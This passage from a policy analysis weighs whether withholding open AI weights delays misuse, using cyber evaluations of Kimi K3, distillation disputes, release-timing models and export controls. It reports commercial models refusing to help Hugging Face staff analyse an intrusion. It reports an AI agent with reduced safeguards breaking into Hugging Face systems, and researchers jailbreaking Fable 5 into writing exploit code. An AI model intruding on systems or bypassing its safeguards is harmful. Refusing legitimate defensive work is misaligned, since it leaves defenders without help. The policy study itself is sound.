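The lag was longer on the simulated attacks, which are closer to what a criminal would want a model to do. But AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulations, and a model may get stuck on them because it loses track of a long plan, not because it lacks hacking skill. AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lags may be slightly shorter.

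The open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that, at advertised rates, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A misuser with a less capable open model may be able to afford many more attempts.

These figures describe the past, and AISI warns that open models may not repeat the latest jumps by closed models on the same schedule. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI also warns against using the results to draw conclusions about other abilities. Open models could lag by five months in hacking and by much more or less in biology.

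### Kimi K3

The best test of these estimates so far is Kimi K3, a general-purpose model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it through a website and an API on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the leading American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in one set of web programming tests. Until then, American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

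Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledged that the model trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. On DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, K3 scored 67.5, against 70 for Fable 5 and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap with Fable 5 was wider on a set of very hard academic questions, where K3 scored 43.5 against 53.3.

The gap was wider still in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 together before Moonshot published the weights, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They disabled the American models' outer safeguards so that refusals would not lower those models' scores. On 41 real flaws in browser software, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it on about 20. In AISI's main simulated network attack, K3 completed an average of 17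 of 32 steps, while the best closed models averaged 28.5.

K3 was still clearly better than GLM-5.2, which had averaged 11 steps, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The Decoder judges that the results fit the earlier estimate of four to seven months. In the same month, K3 was level with the frontier in one kind of programming and months behind it in hacking. A regulator who used a general ranking to estimate the delay for a particular danger could therefore be wrong by half a year.

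Publishing K3's weights did not make the model equally available to everyone. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about seventy times as many as Evo 2. According to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), only 104 billion parameters are active at a time, which saves computation, but the machine still needs quick access to the rest. Moonshot AI stores each weight in four bits, so the full set takes up about 1.4 terabytes. The company recommends running the model on at least 64 linked specialised chips. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes an estimate of $4 million to $6 million for each rack of suitable hardware.

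This cost is a real barrier to buying the equipment, but a misuser can avoid most of it by renting suitable machines by the hour or paying for Moonshot's own service, which charged $15 per million output tokens at launch. Users of the service must trust Moonshot not to monitor them or close their accounts. The hardware therefore most delays people who have little money and also need privacy. Their wait will end when a much smaller model can do the same things. Puri found that the model size needed to meet a much less demanding standard fell tenfold a year. At that rate, a model with K3's abilities would fit on a good laptop in about two years, but nobody has shown that the size needed for those abilities will fall so fast.

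### The distillation dispute

Distillation is training a model on another model's outputs so that it acquires some of that model's ability. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller versions. They worry about rivals distilling their models, because a rival needs only an account and can do it even if the weights are secure.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of using large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 to build K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out only 15 days before K3, and joked that building a frontier model in that time would be a Guinness world record, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (*白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Xia dated Fable's release to 1 July,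 but Axios reports a June release, so Moonshot may have had longer. Even a few weeks would be too short to train such a model from scratch, but could be long enough to add Fable's outputs to the last stages of training.

The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the charge, and that some credited K3's technical innovations. But Anthropic had made a more detailed accusation in February, before Fable. It said that Moonshot had used hundreds of fraudulent accounts to hold more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, and that technical records from these accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, mentions one case of illicit distillation that involved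 a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Anthropic is a party to the dispute and competes with Moonshot, so outsiders have reason to want the underlying records.

Whatever happened with K3, the possibility of distillation reduces the delay a developer can expect from keeping its weights private, because a rival can start copying as soon as the public can use the model. A model is well protected only if hardly anyone can use it, and then it is of little benefit to anyone else.

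A developer may still be able to slow the copying of particular abilities. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's weak hacking results. If Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers, it would have had fewer answers about hacking to use, because Anthropic's safeguards block many requests on that subject. But the accusation that Moonshot did this is unproven, and K3 may simply have had less training in security. If distillation is the reason, safeguards on a closed model delay both the direct misuse of a dangerous ability and its spread to open models.

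### A model of who waits longest

Release dates show when a substitute exists, but different people take different amounts of time to get hold of one. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, sets out a mathematical model of this difference. It has three groups:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, who have the means to look for a substitute.
- Opportunists, who misuse whatever is easy to get.
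- Defenders, such as the many separate people and organisations that maintain software.

If a developer withholds a model, adversaries and defenders look for an adequate substitute, which they might build, steal, distil, buy through an intermediary or download from a competitor. Commey assumes that each group succeeds at a constant rate. If a group's rate is λ a year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and its chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt).

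Releasing the model would give everyone the capability at once. It adds nothing for people who would have found a substitute by then anyway, so the expected gain at time t is

gain = q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the capability is to the group. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. With q set to 1 for everyone, release adds e^(−0.95), or about 0.39 of the capability, to adversaries after one year and e^(−0.70), or about 0.50, to defenders. Opportunists have almost no way of getting a substitute, so their rate is close to zero and they gain nearly all of it.

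| Time since the decision | Gain to sophisticated adversaries | Gain to defenders | Gain to opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62 | 0.70 | Nearly 1 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | Nearly 1 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | Nearly 1 |

By the same numbers, after two years a restriction withholds little from the adversaries it was probably aimed at and somewhat more from the defenders, while opportunists have hardly begun to catch up.

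The two rates are illustrative. Commey did not estimate them from data and says that existing evidence doesn't reveal them. AISI's lag can't simply replace them, because it is based on when a model came out rather than when a particular group could use it. Small changes in the rates matter. If adversaries took six months on average to find a substitute, their rate would be 2 and their gain after a year would fall to 0.14. If defenders were the faster group, the result would reverse. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, adversaries would gain 0.82 from release and defenders 0.22.

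There is some evidence that a restriction can delay defenders more than attackers. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused to process material containing real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. OpenAI later identified one of its internal research models, running with reduced safeguards, as the main cause of the intrusion. This is a single case, and Commey cautions that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how long it takes to get round them.

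The model's weakest assumption is that each group finds its substitute independently. When Moonshot published K3, everyone able to run it got the same substitute on the same day. Commey acknowledges that the model leaves out such common shocks. These shocks matter most for opportunists, who can download a rival's open model as easily as the one a developer withheld. Their gain from release stays close to 1 only until somebody publishes an equivalent, so the open-closed lag probably estimates their wait better than a rate near zero does.

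### Opportunistic misuse and irreversible loss

Release can be the worse choice even when defenders gain more from it than adversaries do. Commey weighs the value of defenders' gains against the harm from adversaries' and opportunists' gains, plus any lasting loss from being unable to recall the weights. If a unit of capability does as much good in defenders' hands as harm in adversaries' hands, the benefit to defenders after one year exceeds the harm from adversaries by 0.50 − 0.39, or 0.11. Withholding is then better if the extra harm from opportunists and the irreversible loss together exceed 0.11 on the same scale.

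The result can also reverse if the model is more useful to adversaries than to defenders. At the baseline rates, adversaries gain more after a year if the model is at least 1.3 times as useful to them. This could easily be true of a model that finds software flaws, because an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while a defender has to fix them all and get the fixes installed. The imbalance may be greater in biology.

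Commey's fuller calculation compares four policies: keeping the model under the developer's control, giving selected defenders early access before publishing it, publishing it at once with safeguards, and publishing it with almost none. At the baseline values, early access for defenders ranks first, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Permanent control ranks third, and release with almost no safeguards ranks last by a wide margin. Safeguards help even though sophisticated users can remove them, because Commey assumes that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. That figure looks high, since most of the open models in Reflection AI's comparison refused at most 36% of high-risk biological requests.

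Commey then varied thirteen of the inputs across 2,048 combinations. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18% and release without safeguards in 7%. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. When Commey allowed the inputs to vary more widely, the share for permanent control rose to 32%, almost equal to the share for release with safeguards. The amount of opportunistic misuse had a large effect, with permanent control best in 2.5% of the cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38% of those in the highest.

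The percentages therefore don't justify a general policy of release or restriction. The model is more useful for identifying what a regulator needs to find out. In this calculation, whether to restrict a model can depend as much on how many casual misusers a release would create and how bad the worst irreversible outcome could be as on whether determined adversaries would get the capability anyway. Much of the debate about open weights concerns that last question.

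If a state already has an equivalent model, withholding another one does not reduce what that state can do, but may deprive defenders of a tool. Only the delay to other people could then justify the restriction.

### Defender-first windows and Claude Mythos Preview

A defender-first window gives selected defenders access to a model before its developer releases it more widely. The window protects people only if the defenders find weaknesses, repair them and get the repairs into use before the wider release and before adversaries find a substitute for the model.

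Commey gives the chance of meeting this condition as

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy their protection, λ is the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. At the baseline values, defenders take about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and adversaries just over a year (λ = 0.95). A one-year window then succeeds 70% of the time and a one-month window 18%. Lengthening the window has a limited effect, because even an endless one succeeds only 72% of the time. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and adversaries fast (λ = 4), a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time, and most of the year is wasted.

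Anthropic opened a window of this kind in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. It expected similar capabilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to repair important software first. It gave access to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. The model soon found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

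By 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). People still had to check, report and repair each flaw, and that work, rather than finding flaws, now limited progress. In open-source software alone, the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical, according to a passage of the update quoted in skybrian's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

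In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders would need to check its claims. The first objection is serious, because finding flaws gives defenders no head start if nobody repairs them. One month may also have been too early to judge, since even Commey's fairly optimistic baseline gives defenders about five months on average. Flaws can still be exploited after a patch is released, and Anthropic's September report on misuse describes criminals who race to do so before everyone has installed it.

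Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If that is right, adversaries already had a substitute and the restriction delayed almost none of them. AISI's tests suggest otherwise, at least for hacking ability as a whole, because AISI counted Mythos Preview among the largest jumps it had seen. K3's results suggest that no open model had caught up by July, three months into the window. If the usual lag of four to seven months applied to Mythos, an open equivalent would have arrived between August and November 2026. AISI's warning about the size of the jump is a reason to expect it somewhat later.

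Mythos is an imperfect example because Anthropic has not published its weights. In June it opened Fable 5 to the public as a hosted model with safeguards against harmful hacking. The deadline for defenders therefore depended mostly on when competitors chose to publish something comparable, and a developer planning a window cannot control that.

Commey recommends tying the end of a window to results, such as tested patches and coverage of widely used open-source software, rather than to a date. This is sensible, but a developer with commercial reasons to prolong the window could easily use unmet milestones as an excuse. An outside body could keep the list of milestones and publish how many of them the defenders have met.

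The same approach helps much less in biology, because vaccines, better ventilation and disease surveillance take years to put in place, while a software company can send a repair to millions of machines in a day. If protection took five years on average and adversaries found a substitute at the baseline rate, protection would arrive first only about 17% of the time, even if the early-access window never closed. Early access could still help developers of medicines or screening tools, but a regulator should not assume that a few months of it will leave the public protected.

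### Delay by class of model

Withholding a frontier model's weights delays access to similar capabilities by only about half a year in hacking and perhaps eight months in general ability, judging by the best open models of mid-2026. People who cannot afford large machines wait longer, and a state with its own frontier model does not wait at all. A developer that withholds each new generation can keep opportunists half a year behind every time, which is more useful than a single six-month delay. This works only while its open competitors remain behind. If a leading developer published its best model, the lag would disappear, and competitors could study and build on the weights.

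A delay of half a year gives companies time to repair a good deal of software if they start at once. It is too short to put most protections against biological attack in place, so the case for restricting a frontier model on biological grounds depends more on stopping misuse during the delay. Safeguards that make closed models hard to distil may lengthen the delay for biological capabilities.

Restricting a low-capability model usually delays no one, because anyone refused it can download another that is as good or better. The exception is the first small model to offer a particular ability on ordinary computers. Withholding it would delay people without access to larger machines, though probably not by much, given how quickly small models have improved.

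Restricting a narrow model could delay people by anything from no time to many years. A new restriction on the eight Red biological tools that are already fully open would delay nobody. A specialist team could probably recreate a model based on public data within months, but a novice would have to wait for somebody else to publish one. Delays would probably be longest for a model that depends on unpublished laboratory results, because a rival would have to repeat the experiments. Nobody has measured the lag between open and closed biological models, although AISI has done so for hacking. Until someone does, the time it took to produce the data is a better guide to the delay than any comparison of chatbots.

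## Choosing a restriction that can be enforced

A government has more power over an AI model on the day before its developer publishes the weights than it ever has afterwards. The main controls on open models differ in how much of their effect survives publication, and the heaviest ones don't necessarily keep the most:

| Control | What it involves | What it can reach once copies exist |
|---|---|---|
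| Testing before release | The developer looks for dangerous abilities and reports the results | No copies, though the results tell defenders what to prepare for |
| Staged or managed access | The developer admits one group of users at a time, or checks who they are | Users of a hosted model, but nobody with a full copy |
| Withholding data or components | The developer leaves hazardous material out of training, or keeps part of the model private | Every copy, until somebody retrains it |
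| Liability for hosts and distributors | Companies that store, run or pass on a model answer for resulting harm | Large websites and cloud companies, but not private machines |
| Licensing | The developer needs official approval to publish | Later versions, and companies the government can fine |
| Prohibition | Nobody may publish the model or, in the strictest form, possess it | People who obey the law |

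### How far each control reaches

Testing is the lightest option because a developer doesn't have to act on a bad result unless it has promised to or the law requires it. The American testing scheme President Trump created in June 2026 is voluntary, so officials who found a serious problem would have to persuade the developer to act or use another law.

Staged access gives testers and defenders time with a model before everyone else gets it. Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, released GLM-5.3 this way because of the danger of misuse. According to Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then more people got access, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI issued its statement on the release in mid-August,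 and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported the weights' publication in October. Moonshot AI, by comparison, published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after putting the model online.

Managed access never opens the download to the general public, but it gives each approved user a complete copy, which they could leak. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its first Llama model, and about a week later someone posted them on a public file-sharing network. A hosted interface avoids this problem because the weights stay on the developer's machines.

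Withholding data keeps working after a model's files have spread, because every copy lacks the same knowledge until somebody restores it. Developers may one day be able to withhold parts of a model too. Tse and colleagues cite experiments that confine chosen abilities to separate modules during training, so that developers can leave them out of the published version. Researchers have shown this only at small scale. Encrypted weights that run only with the developer's authorisation are also untested in frontier models.

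Of the possible restrictions, liability can do the most about models that are already public. Most people get open models from a few large websites, such as Hugging Face and China's ModelScope, or use them through a company that runs them. Tse and colleagues describe these distributors and deployers as the main remaining means of control once a developer has lost it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also urges policymakers to pay more attention to firms that provide access to models. Such a firm has assets and a reputation to protect, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to remove a dangerous model or check who downloads it.

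But hosts have far more models than they can inspect. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that Hugging Face alone had more than two million public models by 2025. Users also upload modified versions, often without the original's restrictions on use. European rules make someone who modifies a general-purpose model responsible for it only if the change is significant. Gomes points out that removing safeguards takes so little computing power that it would not count as significant. Courts have yet to settle who is responsible when one person publishes a model, another modifies it and a third causes harm.

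Licensing and prohibition work well before a model is released but poorly afterward. A licensing authority can refuse publication or attach conditions, but it needs a defensible threshold and enough skilled staff to decide quickly. A ban is simpler to write, but to enforce one after publication, police would have to search private computers for files that are easy to hide. Universities and companies would delete their copies long before criminals did.

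### Two proposals for graded release

A regulator can combine these controls, using light ones for most models and heavier ones as the risk rises. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show that it is safe.

Under the plan proposed by Özcan and colleagues, most models would remain fully open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already share sensitive data this way. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous even with these restrictions.

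They suggest using a safety case as evidence, a structured argument that links precise claims about a system to the support for those claims. They want national AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Formal international standards would be better in principle but take too long to write.

Özcan and colleagues want common thresholds mainly because companies now reach conflicting decisions. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons. Around the same time, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues concede that those benchmarks don't match Anthropic's risk tests, so R1 may not have been as dangerous. That uncertainty is a good reason to test both models in the same way.

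The framework by Tse and colleagues is more specific. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.AI. It sorts frontier open-weight models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that users modify for harm | Publish the weights with documentation, and follow their effects |
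| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, admit approved users, or host the model while evaluating whether to publish |
| Red | The model crosses a red line for a particular danger, such as biological or cyber attack | Suspend release until a new evaluation |

Red lines are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines are early signs that a model is approaching one. To judge where a model stands relative to these lines, developers consider where people will run it, who might misuse it, what a modified version could do and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues would set the threshold lower for an open model than for a hosted one, because publishing the weights removes the filters and account checks that reduce a hosted model's risk.

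The framework also asks developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could get from the model by retraining it, and to give auditors full access to the weights. Developers should compare the results with existing tools and closed models, and repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially change the training data, the design, the tools the model can use or the method of release. A model more capable than the best closed models needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit. One that matches them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation.

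This scale sensibly puts the greatest burden on models without a substitute. However, the best open model would be a better baseline than the leading closed models. A model some way behind those may still be the most capable one a misuser can run in private, yet the scale could require only light tests for it.

The zones also depend on what Tse and colleagues call a holistic judgment, so two honest assessors could place the same model differently. Z.AI would be judging its own products, and nobody outside the company could overrule it. Counting society's resilience is also a problem, because a model published in a country with strong defences becomes available in countries without them.

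### What American law leaves out

Neither proposal has the force of law. In the United States, the NTIA's 2024 report on open-weight models advised the government to monitor the models instead of restricting them. Officials would collect and evaluate evidence of risk, and be ready to act if the evidence became strong enough. This was reasonable when the first trials had found little uplift. But monitoring protects people only if the government can act on a warning, and it has few ways to act once weights are published.

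American export regulations exclude published software and technology, which is why the AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict open weights. The exclusion is worth having because it also stops officials from requiring licences for textbooks and scientific papers. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, count this gap in American law among the reasons Beijing supports open release.

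The government could try to narrow the exclusion. According to an article in Just Security, a website on law and national security, export controls on open models would force developers to check users' identities, which would end open access, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. Both points are sound, because export law restricts access by nationality and location, and a would-be attacker may be an American living in the United States.

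Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious one is the developer, provided that officials act before it publishes the weights.

### The directive of June 2026

Ten days after President Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two models that were still on their developer's machines. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 was available to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. On 12 June the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States.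 Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. It says that when Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, many less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

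If this is right, the behaviour that prompted the order gave misusers almost nothing they couldn't already get. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but outsiders with access to the other models could repeat the comparison. A government that had made the comparison first might have asked for a fix instead of shutting down the service.

The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised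 the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for joint research.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, takes the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable abilities are available elsewhere. That is probably part of the explanation. But the government obtained a stronger filter and several commitments, so the order was not a complete failure as a bargaining tool.

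It had this effect only because Anthropic hosted the models. The company could switch them off worldwide, improve the safeguards and switch them on again. American export law is therefore easier to apply to a hosted model than to a published one, which the developer can no longer correct.

After the dispute, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Under the draft, severity depends on how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work remains to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. With small changes, officials could apply the same criteria to an open release, and the comparison with existing tools would have been particularly useful on 12 June.

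### The American dispute over Chinese models

In July 2026 the debate in Washington turned to Chinese models. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 and was accused of distilling an American model, some administration officials suggested they were about to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation, according to Tech Policy Press. The legal website Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table". Another idea under discussion was to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

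Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations replied in an August letter that warned against broad restrictions on open models. Several of them have money at stake, including Nvidia, which sells chips for running such models, and Microsoft, which rents out computers that run them. Their warning could still be correct. A ban on Chinese models would do little to stop misuse, because K3's weights are already public. Sanctions on Moonshot might persuade American companies to stop hosting the model but would not remove it from anyone else's computer.

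Retaliation for copying, the motive for the proposed restrictions, is also a poor basis for grading models. It would restrict Chinese models however harmless they were, but not equally capable American ones. A regulator concerned with weapons would treat equally capable models alike, whichever country they came from.

The article in Tech Policy Press agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but argues that the industry campaign claimed too much. It says developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. This is the better position, because the letter's case against broad restrictions does not show that a developer should be free to publish a frontier model without testing it.

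### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government has begun to reconsider whether its companies should keep publishing open models, which American arguments against restricting such models often assume they will. In July 2026 China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. The most restrictive option was barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. By August, Cheung and Wang saw a three-tier policy taking shape, under which developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

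On 16 October China published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of the technology behind AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. According to EconoTimes, it would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering software flaws.

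China's commerce ministry says most AI technology would remain freely exportable. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would apply when a company deploys overseas a model containing restricted technology, and open-source exports would have a simplified licence. Technology that is already public would be exempt.

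The Chinese draft's main restriction is therefore nearly the opposite of the American directive's. The directive restricted foreigners' use of two hosted models, while American export rules exclude published weights. The draft would leave hosted use alone and review transfers of the model itself, which is the better target if the aim is to prevent irreversible spread.

But preventing weapons is only one of Beijing's aims. In Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the ministry cites the risk that attackers will use AI-generated malicious code against important information systems. The same draft covers methods of making solar cells, where the concern is plainly commercial. A rule with mixed aims may restrict a harmless model that is valuable to Chinese industry and allow the release of a dangerous one that has no such value.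 Political control at home seems a less likely motive. According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, fear of dissidents is unlikely to cause a clampdown on open models, because identity checks and surveillance already give officials firm control of China's internet.

Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not issued a final list by early December. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared, but registration has not stopped open release so far. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with Chinese state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas.

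*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from CNAS, describes the draft as a potential shift away from China's long support for open models. If the shift goes ahead, it will change the estimates of delay, because Chinese companies make most of the leading open models. A misuser refused an American model might wait much longer than half a year for a Chinese substitute. American restrictions would then achieve more, but they would also place a greater burden on legitimate users, who would have fewer models to choose from.

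### Displacement to less visible models

Gomes argues that a restriction can make the world less safe if people who lose access have no supervised alternative. They may turn to informal sources, depend more on foreign cloud companies or move to suppliers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then see less of what people were doing without having reduced the danger much.

Gomes supports this with evidence from other restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people evade rules when something they want is available. But the employees could use prohibited tools because other companies offered them to the public. An unpublished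 model has no such supplier unless someone steals it.

Displacement is therefore a strong objection when a good substitute already exists, as it usually does for low-capability models. It is a much weaker objection to withholding a model with a dangerous ability that no open model has. Gomes also accepts that a restriction would push fewer people into unmonitored use if governments paired it with affordable, monitored access to capable models.

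Gomes prefers to leave weights open and put checks in the chips that run them. A chip could certify what software it was running, for example, or limit large workloads that lacked certification. This might eventually help with models that need a data centre. It would do little about small models, because people already own millions of computers without such checks.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

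Restrictions on open weights leave people more dependent on the companies that host closed models. Few countries have the means to build their own models. Gomes cites a count in which only 39 countries had public cloud regions, which are clusters of data centres that outside customers can rent from. Thirty of those countries had regions with the specialised chips used for AI. The United States and China together had 49 such regions, and the rest of the world had 52.

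The June directive gave other countries a practical reason to worry, because users around the world lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks over a dispute between one company and one government. A hospital in Brazil running an open model on its own machines would have kept its access. In August, Just Security published a warning that shutting down American open-weight development would probably send the world's governments, universities and start-ups to Chinese models without affecting Chinese progress.

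The strength of this objection depends on which models a rule covers. Gomes notes that countries without advanced chips mostly download smaller models that fit on conventional servers. A restriction confined to the most dangerous frontier releases would leave those models available, so it would harm these countries less than a general restriction. They would still lose the chance to adapt the best models, and would have good reason to ask for guaranteed access in return. A supplier could promise not to cut off hospitals and public services without notice, much as nuclear suppliers have offered reliable fuel to countries that give up enrichment.

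### Losses to defenders and researchers

Restrictions also make it harder to find faults in AI, because testers cannot imitate an attacker as closely if they cannot modify the model as the attacker would. Tse and colleagues add that companies can adapt an open model for their own security work without depending on an outside supplier. Hugging Face's staff needed to do this when commercial models refused to help them analyse an intrusion.

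Managed access can replace part of what these people would lose. Approved researchers could study the weights in a secure computing environment, and security teams could use a hosted version with fewer restrictions. But a team under attack can't wait two weeks for a credential check, so the developer would have to approve security teams in advance. Students and independent researchers would probably still find it harder to get access. Those losses are easier to justify for a few exceptional models than for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

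### Free speech

In the United States, a publication rule must also survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also gave the government more room to regulate code than ordinary writing, because code makes a machine do things.

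Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. But researchers publish weights so that colleagues can examine and build on their work, which resembles scientific communication. A court could reasonably decide either way, and its answer might depend on whether the government restricted the weights for what they enable or for the opinions a model expresses.

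Vagle advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme, whatever the courts decide. That would mean written criteria, a short deadline for officials and a quick appeal to a judge. Besides protecting speech, these safeguards would make it harder for an agency to hold up a model indefinitely or punish a company it disliked. The constitutional objection is therefore more serious for a broad prohibition than for a narrow power to delay a particular release on the basis of test results.

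### Controls for each class of model

Frontier models justify the most demanding process. Their developers should have to test a modified copy before publication and host the model for a period before releasing the weights. During that period, developers would see how people try to misuse the model, and defenders could use the model to find and repair weaknesses. Z.AI's staged release suggests that a company can host a model first and still publish the weights.

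A regulator also needs the power to delay publication, since testing achieves little if a developer can ignore the result. Officials should use it only when tests show that the model would give misusers substantially more help than existing open models do. The delay should expire unless officials renew it with new evidence. If only one country had this power, a misuser might only have to wait for a release from another. China's registration system at least gives Beijing a point at which it could run similar tests. AsiaOne reports that the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September. Parallel checks in both countries are a more realistic goal for now than a joint licensing agency.

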